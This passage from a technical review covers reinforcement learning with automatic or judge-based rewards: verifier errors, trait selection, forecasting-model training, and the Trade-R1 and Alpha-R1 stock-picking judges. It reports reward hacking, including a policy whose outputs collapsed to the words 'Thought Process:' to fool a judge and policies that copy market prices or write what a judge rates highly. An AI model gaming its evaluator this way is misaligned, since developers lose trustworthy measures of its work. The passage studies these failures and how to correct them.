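The unsound traces in the example spread because they received more reward than sound ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that errors can spread even when they receive the same reward as sound traces. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the standard name for training on automatic checks of answers.

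Their verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of all responses that it accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), and for small changes Δp and Δq it changes by

(1 − q)Δp − pΔq

The first term is the correctness gained from higher acceptance, and the second is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted responses is wrong. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever p is rising and the second term is larger than the first. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 65% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 40% to 48%, correct responses fall from 36% to about 34% of all responses.

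Whether q grows depends on how the policy learns. Take the simplest case, a policy with one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable parameter. Under ordinary gradient ascent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the reward, the log-odds of the error against the correct response change at the rate

p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The ratio of the error to the correct response rises if the error is already the more common of the two, and falls otherwise. The exponential-weights update would leave this ratio unchanged, because both responses earn the same reward. The 2q comes from a term that Moya and colleagues call hack bias, which reflects how much of the reward already comes from errors. The −1 is their leakage term, which depends on whether learning to prefer correct over rejected responses also favours errors over correct responses.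 In a neural network, different responses share parameters, so leakage can be positive, and errors can then grow even if they start out rare.

In simulations of a simple decision problem, correctness rose throughout training when q began at 10%, rose and then fell when it began at 30%, and fell from the start when it began at 50%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone cannot reliably expose the problem. The same verifier could give the same verdicts in two worlds, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. The prompts, responses, rewards and updates would then follow the same probabilities in both worlds, so any alarm based on them would go off equally often. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

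This worst-case result assumes nothing about which accepted responses are correct. In practice, a reader who knows arithmetic can spot a wrong sum, which adds information that the verifier's verdicts don't contain. The proposed remedy adds such information systematically.

The remedy, projected audit correction, starts by auditing some of the accepted responses to find out which are correct. The training code finds the change in the policy's parameters that would make the wrong ones less likely, removes the part that would alter how fast acceptance grows, and adds the rest to the ordinary update. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so with acceptance growing as before, any reduction in errors produces an equal gain in correct responses. The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the pull towards errors, and the proof assumes that the audits cover every accepted error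 the policy still produces.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. After training with ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the method, correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a quarter of them were. The second result suggests that auditing a fraction of responses can work, but the task had only one planted flaw, so a small sample was enough to reveal it. An evaluator of forecasts could have many flaws, including rare ones that a small sample might miss.

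### Why studies of imperfect verifiers disagree

Some researchers conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others report that verifier errors ruin training. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and argue that most of these findings are consistent with each other once the errors are separated by type.

Most studies that reached the reassuring conclusion flipped rewards at random. A policy cannot learn to provoke random errors, so their main effect is to weaken the signal, as the formula describes. In one such experiment, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

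Collapse occurs mainly when a feature of the response triggers false acceptance and the policy can produce that feature. A judge in one study tended to accept any response that opened like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Even a low initial error rate can lead to collapse. In the exponential-weights example, the trigger's rarity only delayed the takeover. A real policy, however, must sample the trigger often enough to learn from it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in one controlled experiment tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its reward advantage.

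Systematic errors that the policy cannot provoke have milder effects. One example is a wrong answer key for certain questions, since the policy does not choose its questions. Gupta and Joshi find that such errors gradually lower accuracy or do limited harm.

Their account is persuasive as a general pattern but less useful for predicting how a particular training run will go. They classify a false acceptance as exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and with a natural judge, researchers may discover the trigger only after the policy has exploited it. The formula for random errors also has exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although 1 − a − b was still 0.4. In coding experiments that held this factor at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections,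 although the formula predicts no difference.

### Measuring why a trait spreads

Unsoundness is one of many traits that can become more common during training. In December 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with measurements, and to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. Apollo Research reports that empirical tests across reinforcement-learning pipelines and models support the framework.

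Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, independently developed a related framework and arrived at the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In biology, the equation splits the change in a trait's average into two parts. The selection term is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and the transmission term covers changes between parent and offspring. If a trait belongs to the text itself, and training only changes how often the policy writes each text, selection accounts for the whole change. For the exponential-weights update with a small step size,

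change in the trait's share ≈ step size × covariance(reward, trait)

If the trait is unsoundness and a share s of traces is sound, the covariance is −(1 − a − b)s(1 − s). The factor 1 − a − b therefore determines both the strength of the signal and how fast unsound traces spread. In the 44-update example, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, close to the actual rise from 10.0% to 10.9% in the first update.

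A trait can also spread when the evaluator ignores it. Suppose a judge accepts 50 of 100 traces without considering how they begin. If 30 of the accepted traces and 15 of the rejected ones open with a verdict, the covariance between acceptance and that opening is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.075. With a step size of 0.1, one update raises the share of such openings from 45% to about 45.8%. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In their experiments on language models trained with GRPO, estimates from the equation closely tracked the traits measured in sampled responses.

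The covariance gives the direction and speed of a change but does not explain why rewarded traces have the trait. Announcing a verdict early might help the policy reason, or it might be common among traces the judge rates highly for other reasons. Researchers would have to change the openings and have the judge rate the traces again to find out whether the openings affect its ratings.

How common a trait is before training also matters. In the behavioural selection model, a qualitative account published by Redwood Research, the outcome depends both on how training selects patterns of thinking through the behaviour they cause and on the prior probabilities of those patterns. In the 44-update example, the prior is the starting share of 10%.

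### Applying the results to reasoning traces

Cai et al. and Moya et al. derived and tested their results for responses with a definite right answer, and most of the studies in *Checking the Checkers* also involve grading answers. But the error-rate formula works for anything that should either pass or fail, including reasoning. It also extends to a judge that gives graded scores, with 1 − a − b replaced by the average score of sound traces minus that of unsound ones.

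Constant error rates are harder to assume for traces, because a judge might respond to many features of a trace, including length, tone and the number of sources cited, and the policy controls all of them. Gupta and Joshi's evidence on exploitable errors is therefore probably a better guide than their evidence on random errors.

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. This assumption is even less realistic for a judge of reasoning, which may reject a valid but unusual argument. They acknowledge that if the verifier rejects some correct responses, the policy may stop producing them, so total correctness can fall even as accepted errors decline.

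Audits pose the greatest difficulty. An auditor can be certain of the correct answer in the digit task, but much of the reasoning in a forecast can't be checked that way, so the auditor is another evaluator that makes its own errors. If it overrates confident prose as the first judge does, it will approve the same unsound traces and the correction will not suppress them. Adding more judges may help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading language-model judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes.

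## Training experiments in which the outcome sets the score and nobody reads the trace

In at least five experiments since 2025, researchers have trained forecasting models using a formula that compares the model's probability with the outcome. All five produced better forecasts. Confident prose has no effect on the score, so this method avoids the errors of a judge who reads the trace, but it provides no direct check on the reasoning.

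### Forecasting experiments

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and later added 100,000 that another language model had written from news articles. The model being trained read headlines from before the forecast date, reasoned about them and gave a probability. It was trained on each question only once, in date order, because it learned the outcomes when questions were repeated.

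*Future-as-Label*, from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, trained a larger policy on fewer questions. The forecasting company Mantic describes another experiment in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic's research agents collected evidence for every question before training began. The policy then described several scenarios for when the event might happen, and software turned these into a probability that it would happen by the question's deadline.

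The policies in those three experiments were given their evidence, while those in the other two had to search for it. *FutureWorld* issues up to 500 questions each evening about the following day and updates the policy a day later. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replays past events from Polymarket. Its policy, AlphaBet, forecasts each event on several dates and can open only news articles published by the date of the forecast.

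| Study | Policy | Training data | Reward | Test score before and after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 110,000 questions | Brier | Brier 0.215 → 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 questions | Logarithmic | Brier 0.247 → 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 questions | Brier | Metaculus score 38.6 → 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: slightly below 45.8 |
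| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasts | Brier | Brier 0.731 → 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

The rows are not comparable because the test questions differ. Ye and colleagues also add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so their Brier score can reach 2. The Metaculus score is a rescaled logarithmic score, with 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. *FutureWorld* reports its training results as charts, which show accuracy and Brier scores generally improving over eight days of training for three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

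The 0.190 in the first row combines seven forecasts per question. The best model trained on the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone scored 0.199, so averaging may account for part of the improvement. Mantic's gain depended heavily on the evidence supplied. Without the research agents and scenario tools, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the policy never reached 38.6, the full system's score before training.

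Prediction markets also remained much more accurate. Polymarket prices scored 0.151 and the seven-forecast ensemble scored 0.190 on the same questions, and AlphaBet's average logarithmic score was 0.40 below the crowd's.

A model can improve its scores without reasoning any better. If only 75% of the events to which it gives a 90% probability happen, it can give 75% instead. Forecasts are well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In *Future-as-Label*, the average gap between the two before training was 0.22 on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The average of the squared gaps is at least the square of the average gap, or 0.047, so replacing each forecast with the observed frequency for its probability range would have lowered the Brier score by roughly that much or more. Training lowered it by 0.068. Better calibration alone could therefore explain about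 two thirds of the gain, although this is a rough estimate from only 293 test questions.

### Finding evidence and reporting a probability

Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's avoidable error into two parts. Let q be the probability that the whole news archive supports on the forecast date, h the probability that the articles the policy found support, and p the probability it reports. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score,

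average of (q − p)² = average of (q − h)² + average of (h − p)²

The first term on the right is the information gap, which is the loss from missing evidence. The second is the reporting gap, which is the loss from misjudging the evidence found. The equation holds because h is the average of q over all cases where the policy would have found the same articles. It also requires that no information about the outcome has leaked into the archive or the report.

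Suppose the policy fails to find a court filing in the archive. In half of such cases the filing raises the chance of a merger to 90%, and in the other half it lowers it to 50%. The right forecast without the filing is 70%, but the policy forecasts 80%. The information gap is (0.2)² = 0.04, because 70% is 20 points off in both cases, and the reporting gap is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Their sum, 0.05, equals the average squared difference between the policy's 80% and the two chances given the filing, which is the average of 0.01 and 0.09.

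Nobody knows q or h for real events, so Ye and colleagues measured the two skills by swapping the evidence that models forecast from. They saved the articles the policy found before and after training, then asked several models to forecast from each collection without searching.

| Forecasting model | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
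| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

All four models did better with the articles found after training, so AlphaBet had learned to find evidence that other forecasters could also use. But changing the articles accounted for only about 0.015 of the total improvement from 0.702 to 0.628, while changing the forecasting model accounted for about 0.06. AlphaBet also beat the untrained model by about 0.035 when neither had any articles. If that advantage carries over when articles are available, nearly half of the total improvement came from a better default forecast and about a third from better use of evidence.

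Training on forecasts of the same event from several dates also helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the full version (lower is better). The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The additional dates add no new outcomes, but they allow the same outcome to be used to score forecasts made from different evidence.

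Another version, in which the policy carried a notebook from one date to the next, scored 0.630, no better than starting afresh each time. Ye and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this was because each forecast was rewarded separately, so training did not reward notes for improving later forecasts.

### How dividing by the standard deviation distorts forecasts

Ye and colleagues also show what standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation does to a forecast when the groups are large and all responses rest on the same evidence. If outcome k has probability q(k), and the rewards in a group have standard deviation σ(k) when k happens, the update pulls forecasts towards

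target(k) = [q(k)/σ(k)] / [sum of q/σ over all outcomes]

The target equals the true probabilities only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome. In the earlier merger example, using two fixed standard deviations moved the best forecast from 70% to about 83%. But during training, the standard deviations change as the forecasts change, and the distortion compounds.

Suppose the event has a true chance of 70% and the policy's forecasts, p, have an average of m and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The Brier reward is −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not. Near m, the slopes of these two rewards are 2(1 − m) and 2m in size, so the rewards have standard deviations of about 0.04(1 − m) and 0.04m.

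| Average forecast | Standard deviation if the event happens | Standard deviation if it does not | Target of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.012 | 0.028 | 84% |
| 85% | 0.006 | 0.034 | 93% |
| 95% | 0.002 | 0.038 | 98% |

In this approximation, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the current odds, so the target is right only at the start. When the average forecast reaches the correct 70%, the target is already 84%, and it stays above the forecast until the forecast reaches certainty. The policy therefore drifts towards 100% on events that are more likely than not and towards 0% on events that are less likely than not. The division sharpens the forecast when likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, as they do here. With more than two outcomes, it can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between answers.

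Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in their 2025 experiments. A policy trained with the division, and without safeguards against nonsense text, put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a policy trained without the division. The first policy gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

Ye and colleagues ran a closer comparison, changing only the division. Under a logarithmic reward, the policy scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it (lower is better). The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Under a Brier reward, the scores were 0.763 and 0.673, but 121 of the 3,188 forecasts from the policy trained with the division were invalid and received the worst possible score. Excluding invalid forecasts narrows the gap to about 0.04.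 Neither comparison showed a significant difference in how often the policy's top choice was right, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy would have missed the difference in forecast scores.

The scoring rule matters less than the division, but it does have practical effects. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, possibly because no single Brier reward can be very large. Putting a floor under the logarithmic score also limits the size of the reward, but it makes the rule slightly improper. Suppose the floor is the score for a forecast of 0.1%, and an event has a true chance of 0.05%. The policy then scores better on average by reporting zero than by reporting 0.05%, because the floor caps its loss if the event happens.

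### Rewards from the likelihood of a known text

Likelihood rewards don't require the model to state a probability, so they also work outside forecasting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several of them on Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models. They used two mathematics datasets with checkable answers and two datasets with long reference answers, one containing mathematical proofs and the other general instructions.

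On the checkable problems, rewarding the log-probability of the reference answer gave success rates at least as good as those from a right-or-wrong reward. It also gave much lower perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token), which means the model predicted the text better. On long answers, rewards without the logarithm stopped working because the probability of an exact long text is tiny. If a policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Raising each token to 91% makes the answer nine times as likely but barely changes its absolute probability. The logarithm of that probability rises by 2.2, which is large enough to be a usable signal.

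Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, use a similar reward for fiction. The policy reads a sketch of a novel, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the starting policy then predicts the real next chapter with and without the plan, and the score is

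improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

The reward is 0 for a perplexity improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from there up to 1%, 0.9 up to 2%, and 1 beyond that. For example, a plan that lowers the perplexity from 20.0 to 19.7 improves it by 1.5% and gets a reward of 0.9. These percentages look small because they are averages per token. Over a chapter of 3,000 tokens, a 2% improvement raises the total log-likelihood by about 60 nats.

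Gurung and Lapata trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books and tested on different books. At first, a 7-billion-parameter policy's plans made the real chapter 0.06% harder to predict on average. After training, the frozen model wrote new chapters from the plans, and human readers preferred them to chapters from untrained and conventionally fine-tuned models on almost every criterion. The preference was strongest for science fiction and fantasy.

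The human comparison does not use the reward, so it provides separate evidence that the plans were useful. It provides little evidence about the reasoning before them, because the frozen model received only the plan. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reuses both the task and the reward.

In the forecasting experiments, the score comes entirely from outside the policy, because a resolver or market supplies the outcome and a formula computes the score. Gurung and Lapata's scorer is less independent of the policy. It stays fixed during training, but it started as the same model as the policy and probably shares its gaps in knowledge. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments and in *GeneralThinker* (2026), the current policy is the scorer. *GeneralThinker* replaces the policy's answer with the correct one and rewards the log-probability of that answer given the policy's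 reasoning.

When a policy scores itself with a log-probability reward, one part of the update makes helpful traces more likely and another trains the policy to predict the reference answer directly. The second part can raise the score even if the trace contributes nothing, which may help explain why traces stayed so short on the long-answer tasks. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), citing Kwiatkowski and colleagues, cautions that apparent gains from log-probability rewards may partly reflect shorter traces instead of better reasoning. With a frozen scorer, only the trace or plan can change the score.

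### Whether the reasoning improves

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. In plain terms, reasoning is verifiable if a reader can check it, and causally important if the answer depends on it. An outcome reward measures neither property. Outcome rewards could still improve the reasoning in some experiments, since the conclusion is only that they don't guarantee it.

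In forecasting, outcome rewards have also made the text of the traces worse. Without safeguards, one of the policies that Turtel and colleagues trained in 2025 switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence and broke off words. In response, they added an automatic scorer that read the traces, deducted reward for nonsense, stray foreign text or a missing explanation, and could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. Their largest training runs therefore did not rely on outcomes alone. Even with these safeguards, a policy that forecast better than before still produced some broken sentences in its traces.

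Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report the same kind of damage in a narrower task, estimating a team's chance of winning an American football game while it is being played. Training failed when they based the policy's reward on the result of the game. They attribute the failure to two causes, that a single result is a noisy target and that the update corrupted the reasoning trace.

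To reduce the noise, the researchers replaced each game's result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. Suppose teams in such a position win 70% of the time. A single result is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46, while the win rate over 100 similar games has a standard error of about 0.05. With that win rate as the target, forecasts near 70% score best whoever wins the game. The method needs situations that recur often, such as a football team trailing by three points with five minutes left, so it doesn't suit one-off events such as a particular merger.

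Singh and colleagues excluded the reasoning from the training update to protect it. In one version, the policy gave its forecast without writing a trace. In another, it wrote a trace, but the training code masked it so that only the forecast contributed to the update. The traces could still change indirectly, because the same network produces the trace and the forecast. Singh and colleagues report that the masked version preserved reasoning that led to the forecast, while ordinary training corrupted it.

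The version without a trace, a 7-billion-parameter model, matched the betting market's calibration. It had the same Brier score as a much simpler statistical table and a frontier model without special training. Good forecasts on this task therefore didn't require written reasoning, so an outcome reward was unlikely to reinforce it. Reasoning can probably help more with questions about mergers or elections, because no table of past cases covers them.

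The best evidence of improvement comes from AlphaBet's search. The articles it found helped models that had no part in its training, and AlphaBet gained more from having articles than the untrained model did. Like the human preference for Gurung and Lapata's chapters, these results are evidence of usefulness, but they do not establish that the steps in the traces were valid or that the forecasts depended on them.

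### Mistaken and missing outcomes

An outcome reward depends on an accurate record of what happened. In *Future-as-Label*, the researchers use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model with access to later news, as the resolver that determines each outcome, and they discard any question it cannot resolve with high confidence. They argue that its remaining mistakes add noise that the policy cannot exploit, because the resolver never reads the policy's output. The policy therefore can't fool the resolver with persuasive writing, but the researchers give no error rate, and even random mistakes change which forecast scores best.

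A proper scoring rule trains the policy to predict the recorded outcome. If the resolver reverses 5% of outcomes at random, an event with a true chance of 95% is recorded as Yes 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so the best forecast is 90.5%. If the resolver instead misses one real event in ten and never invents one, the best forecast for the same event is 85.5%. A resolver that records No whenever it finds no news would miss obscure events most often, and the policy could learn that pattern.

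Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions in *FutureWorld* had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, and the system dropped them from training. Some outcomes had not yet reached the source websites, while other events had been postponed or cancelled. Dropping postponed or cancelled events can bias the training data. Suppose 100 events are scheduled, of which 60 happen, 20 are reported as not happening and 20 are postponed. If a postponement should count as a No, the true rate is 60%, but the rate among the remaining questions is 75%. A policy trained on those questions would learn to expect too many events to happen on time.

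### Leaked information and vague questions

The choice of questions can leak information about the future. If a question asks whether something will happen before December and it resolves early, the answer is almost certainly Yes, because it normally can't resolve No until the deadline. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 test set by including only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also placed every test forecast after the last training outcome and used OpenAI's o3 model to find and exclude questions with misdated news. These precautions matter because the differences between models are small. If a leak let a model answer 5% of questions perfectly instead of with a Brier score of 0.20, its average would improve by 0.01, about the gap between the study's ensemble and o1.

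The policy may also remember events from its original training. Ye and colleagues trained it only on events that happened after the model's public release, which is a safer boundary than the developer's stated knowledge cutoff. They also excluded questions where the retrieved evidence already revealed the answer.

According to Thinking Machines' post, Mantic's training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025. The policy could therefore have learned during training about developments that came after a test question was written. Turtel and colleagues' rule about the order of training and test dates prevents this.

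Live questions prevent leaks of this kind, but they do not require the policy to reason. *FutureWorld* lets its agents read prediction markets and betting sites while they research a question. A policy can score well by finding the current price and repeating it without any analysis, and the outcome reward would reinforce that behavior.

When a question is vague, the recorded answer can depend on how the resolver reads it. Suppose the question is whether a company will launch a product by June, and the company releases a trial version to a few customers. One resolver might count that as a launch and another might not. *FutureWorld* uses a language model to remove questions that public evidence cannot settle, and *Future-as-Label* discards those its resolver finds unclear. Mantic decided against testing on a more recent tournament because weak and strong forecasters scored too similarly on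 its questions, which Mantic took as a sign that the questions were poor.

The drawback of strict filtering is that the clearest questions are often the least interesting. *FutureWorld* includes a question about whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a given day, and the 2025 test set contains a similar question about London. Temperature readings settle both beyond dispute, but a policy can learn to answer them from weather forecasts and past temperatures, without much practice at weighing the kind of conflicting evidence involved in a merger or tariff decision.

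## Training experiments in which a judge reads the trace

Several research groups have included a judge's rating of the trace in the reward, so that training can penalise an invented source or a decision that contradicts the evidence. The groups differ in how much weight they give the rating relative to the outcome.

### How Trade-R1 rates an investment decision

*Trade-R1*, by researchers at the Chinese companies StepFun and FinStep and two Shanghai universities, trains an 8-billion-parameter model to pick shares. For each trading day, the model receives a briefing of news, price data and market commentary, and one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or for troubled companies under new management. It writes its reasoning and names the shares to buy. The outcome, r, is the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of the CSI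 300, an index of large Chinese companies.

The briefing runs to nearly 30,000 tokens, which is long enough for a judge to miss things. Software therefore first finds the passages that mention each chosen share and keeps those closest in meaning to what the policy wrote. This leaves the judge, a language model called Doubao-seed-1.8, with about 10,000 tokens. It then gives three ratings between 0 and 1:

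- whether the evidence supports the reasoning
- whether the decision follows from the reasoning
- whether the decision agrees with the evidence

The average of the three is s. The reward multiplies the return by a factor that depends on s:

reward = r(0.5 + s) if r is positive

reward = r(2 − s) if r is zero or negative

A simpler version sets the reward to r + 2s, so a given rating adds the same bonus whatever the market does. The table compares the two versions for returns four percentage points above and below the index.

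| Return | s | Market-only reward | r(0.5 + s) or r(2 − s) | r + 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.2 | +4.0 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| +4 | 0.9 | +4.0 | +5.6 | +5.8 |
| −4 | 0.2 | −4.0 | −7.2 | −3.6 |
| −4 | 0.9 | −4.0 | −4.4 | −2.2 |

Both steps of the rating can miss bad reasoning. The software favours passages that resemble the policy's own text, so the judge is less likely to see a profit warning if the trace ignores it. Averaging also lets good ratings offset a bad one. For example, a trace that invents its main fact but argues well from it might get 0.1 for support, 1.0 for the step to the decision and 0.7 for agreement with the evidence. The average is 0.6, so the reward multiplies any gain by 1.1, which is more than the trace would receive under market-only training.

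The formula treats gains and losses differently because multiplying r by s would favour bad reasoning on losing trades. A loss of 4 would become a penalty of 3.6 with a rating of 0.9, but only 0.8 with a rating of 0.2. When the researchers tried plain multiplication, the average rating was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones, whereas the asymmetric formula kept it at 0.966 on losing trades. They conclude that the policy had learned to lower its ratings to soften losses. But the policy writes its trace before the market moves, so it could only do this if it could partly predict the loss. Ratings may instead have been lower on losing trades because poorly grounded reasoning led to worse choices of shares.

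### What the reward pays for

The two lines of the formula can be combined into one:

reward = 1.25r + (s − 0.75)|r|

The first part is the market return, scaled up slightly. The second part increases with the judge's rating, s, at a rate that depends on the size of the return but not its direction. Raising s by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the reward after either a gain or a loss of 4.

Suppose the returns are pure luck, equally likely to be positive or negative, with an average size of m. The first part of the reward then averages zero, and the expected reward is m(s − 0.75), where s is the judge's rating. With m = 4, a trace rated 0.2 averages −2.2 and a trace rated 0.9 averages +0.6. The policy therefore earns more for traces the judge rates highly, even when the outcome contains no information about the reasoning. That can be desirable, since a careful trace deserves credit in an unlucky month, but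 it also means that market returns don't correct the judge's errors. If the judge overrates confident prose, confident prose earns a higher average reward regardless of the returns.

*Trade-R1* argues instead that the formula protects training from luck. For a profitable trade with a rating near 0, the factor is 0.5, so the variance of the reward falls to a quarter of its market-only value. But this calculation covers only gains. For a losing trade with the same rating, the factor is close to 2, which makes the variance four times its market-only value. If luck follows a normal distribution and gains and losses are counted together, the variance is 1.77 times the market-only value for s = 0 and 1.59 times for s = 1. Most of the increase comes from the factor 1.25, which GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation. After that, the variance is 13% higher than in market-only training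 for the worst traces and 1% higher for the best. The formula therefore slightly increases the effect of luck on the reward for badly reasoned trades, although it was meant to reduce it.

This reward may encourage the policy to take more risk. Once the policy's ratings are above 0.75, m(s − 0.75) grows with m, so the policy can raise its average reward by choosing more volatile shares, even if their expected return is no higher. On Chinese shares, the largest fall from a peak was 12.0% with this reward and 10.9% with market-only training. But it was also 12.0% with the r + 2s version, which has no such incentive, so the result does not confirm the effect.

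### Returns and ratings in two markets

The researchers trained every version on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested it on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training reward | Chinese shares: return | Chinese shares: s | US shares: return | US shares: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 0.897 | 16.9% | 0.774 |
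| Market only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 12.6% | 0.659 |
| r + 2s | 39.4% | 0.956 | 11.4% | 0.758 |
| r(0.5 + s) or r(2 − s) | 37.8% | 0.974 | 15.3% | 0.777 |
| Market index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |

Adding the judge did not clearly improve returns. On Chinese shares, the asymmetric reward beat market-only training by 0.1 points, while the results of repeated runs had standard deviations of about 1.7 points. On US shares, it led by 2.7 points, which is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the untrained model did better than all three trained ones. In both markets, the index had a higher Sharpe ratio (return above a safe investment, divided by volatility) than every trained model. All the runs traded in the same four months, so repeating the training does not show how much of the result was due to luck in that period.

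The traces changed much more than the returns. Market-only training halved the judge's average rating on Chinese shares and raised the reported hallucination rate from 1.9% to 22.5%. The judge's ratings were never used to train that policy, so its training didn't reward exploiting or avoiding the judge's particular tendencies. The lower ratings are therefore good evidence that rewarding returns alone made the traces less grounded.

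The high ratings after training with the judge are harder to interpret, because the test uses the same measure that training rewarded and Doubao-seed-1.8 is the only judge *Trade-R1* names for it. Some of the rise from 0.897 to 0.974 could come from the policy learning to write what this judge rates highly. Raters who had no part in the training could settle the question. The US results are a partial check, since the measure was the same but the material was new to the policy. There, the rating with the asymmetric reward was 0.777, practically the same as the untrained model's 0.774, and hallucinations were slightly more common, at 8.0% compared with 6.9%. So the judge seems to have prevented most of the damage done by market-only training, but the improvement over the untrained model did not carry over to the US material.

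Judging quality affected returns more than the choice of formula did. When the judge read the entire briefing instead of selected passages, the trained policy returned 26.5% on Chinese shares, less than the untrained model. The average rating was also lower, at 0.807, and varied much more. *Trade-R1* attributes this to language models overlooking details in long texts. If that is right, training with a judge that has poor access to the evidence can be worse than no training. The researchers stopped training after a fixed number of steps and leave open whether the policy would learn to get around the judge in a longer run.

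### Alpha-R1 and a judge of consistency

*Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a narrower job. The policy reads a description of the market and chooses up to ten of forty factors, which are numerical signals that investors use to rank shares. A fixed formula then turns the chosen factors into a portfolio of ten shares, held for five days.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, receives the market description, the factor descriptions, the trace and the chosen factors. It does not see the returns. It gives a penalty from 0 to 10 for contradictions, unclear language, invented or irrelevant content, repetition and other irrational statements. If P is the penalty divided by 10, the reward is

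reward = r − P|r|

with a further deduction of 5 if the output is invalid. Setting s = 1 − P shows how close this is to *Trade-R1*. Alpha-R1 multiplies losses by the same factor, 2 − s, and gains by s instead of 0.5 + s. When returns are pure luck, the reward averages −mP. A clean trace earns nothing on average and a flawed one loses, so Alpha-R1 gives no bonus for choosing volatile shares.

Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as a check on consistency, not proof that a trace is faithful or a factor profitable. Three reviewers with finance training scored some of the traces without knowing the returns, and the judge showed "high directional agreement" with them. This agreement is reassuring about obvious failures but much less informative than false acceptance and false rejection rates.

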